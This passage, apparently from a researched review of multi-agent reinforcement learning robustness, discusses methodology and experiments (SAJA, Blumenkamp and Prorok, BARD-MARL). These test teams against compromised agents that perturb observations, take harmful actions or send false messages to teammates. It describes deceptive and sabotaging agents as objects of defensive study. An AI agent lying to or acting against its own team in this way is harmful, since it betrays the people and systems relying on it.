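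Letting the critic learn faster than the policy generally helped, which fits the convergence theory for actor-critic methods. Giving all agents the same neural network generally hurt, but it helped in traffic, where the agents have similar jobs. Two common techniques for stabilising training, GAE and PopArt, also lowered performance on average. In extra tests on other benchmarks, they helped with simulated walking robots but made little difference elsewhere.

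Early stopping raised robustness by 13.6% on average, the undisturbed return by 2.9% and resilience by 2.5%. Early stopping here meant keeping the saved version of the team with the highest total score on these three measures, so some improvement on them was guaranteed. It would be fairer to select the version using one set of attacks and evaluate it using another.

The study covers harmful actions but not false messages. Altered observations are the closest it comes to false messages, but they deceive an agent through its own sensors rather than through a teammate. Some of the traffic agents exchange messages with their neighbours, but no test makes any of them send false ones. No run combines two kinds of disturbance, and all the disturbances start after training.

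The strength of the harshest action test is also unclear. The main text gives a 0.2 probability that harmful behaviour replaces a single agent's normal policy, but the appendix gives a probability of 1 for the learned attack, which would be much closer to a Byzantine agent.

### Experiments that combine both channels

Recent experiments in which one member both lies to its teammates and acts against them are hard to find. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv, three limited to 2025 and 2026, found none that trained the false messages and harmful actions together. The searches covered adversaries that manipulate both messages and actions, Byzantine agents with false information and a malicious policy, simultaneous attacks on communication and actions, and jointly trained adversarial messages and actions. Such an experiment may still exist under another description or in a journal.

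Guo and colleagues' *SAJA* comes closest to such a test. It attacks teams of three or six predators chasing prey. At each step, the attack picks some of the predators at random and makes small changes to what they observe, so that they choose worse actions, and then to the actions themselves. This lowered the team's reward more than altering only observations or only actions did. It also got past three defences that each prepare agents for only one kind of attack, two for altered observations and one for harmful actions.

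This result doesn't show by itself that combining the attacks does extra damage. In the invented example, if the two losses simply added up, the return would be 3, which is also lower than the 9 and 4 from the separate attacks. To find out whether there is extra damage, a tester has to compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. The attack may also be weaker than it could be, because it chooses the changed actions as if the false observations were true. Since it tampers with the victims' own observations, it resembles a hacked sensor more than a lying teammate.

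Blumenkamp and Prorok's 2020 experiment included a lying teammate but covered only three of the four conditions. In a task where six agents had to cover one side of a divided floor, the cooperative agents' return was 52.9 with no selfish agent, 47.5 with a silent one and 34.8 with one that could send messages. The experiment did not test a member that lies but otherwise cooperates, so we can't tell how much of the further loss of 12.7 came from the lies alone and how much from their combination with selfish actions.

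*BARD-MARL* allows a compromised traffic signal to have both false observations and harmful actions, but its experiments test four attacks one at a time. The results still show that testing a defence against only one attack can be misleading. On a grid of 25 signals, the best detector for inverted observations had an average AUC of 0.752 against that attack but only 0.364, worse than guessing, against signals stuck on one phase. On a grid of 100 signals, another version scored 0.905 against stuck signals and 0.571 against inverted observations.

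Good detection didn't guarantee better traffic either. Cutting communication with the flagged signals failed to meet the study's criteria for success across all conditions, and in one test with random noise it made traffic significantly worse.
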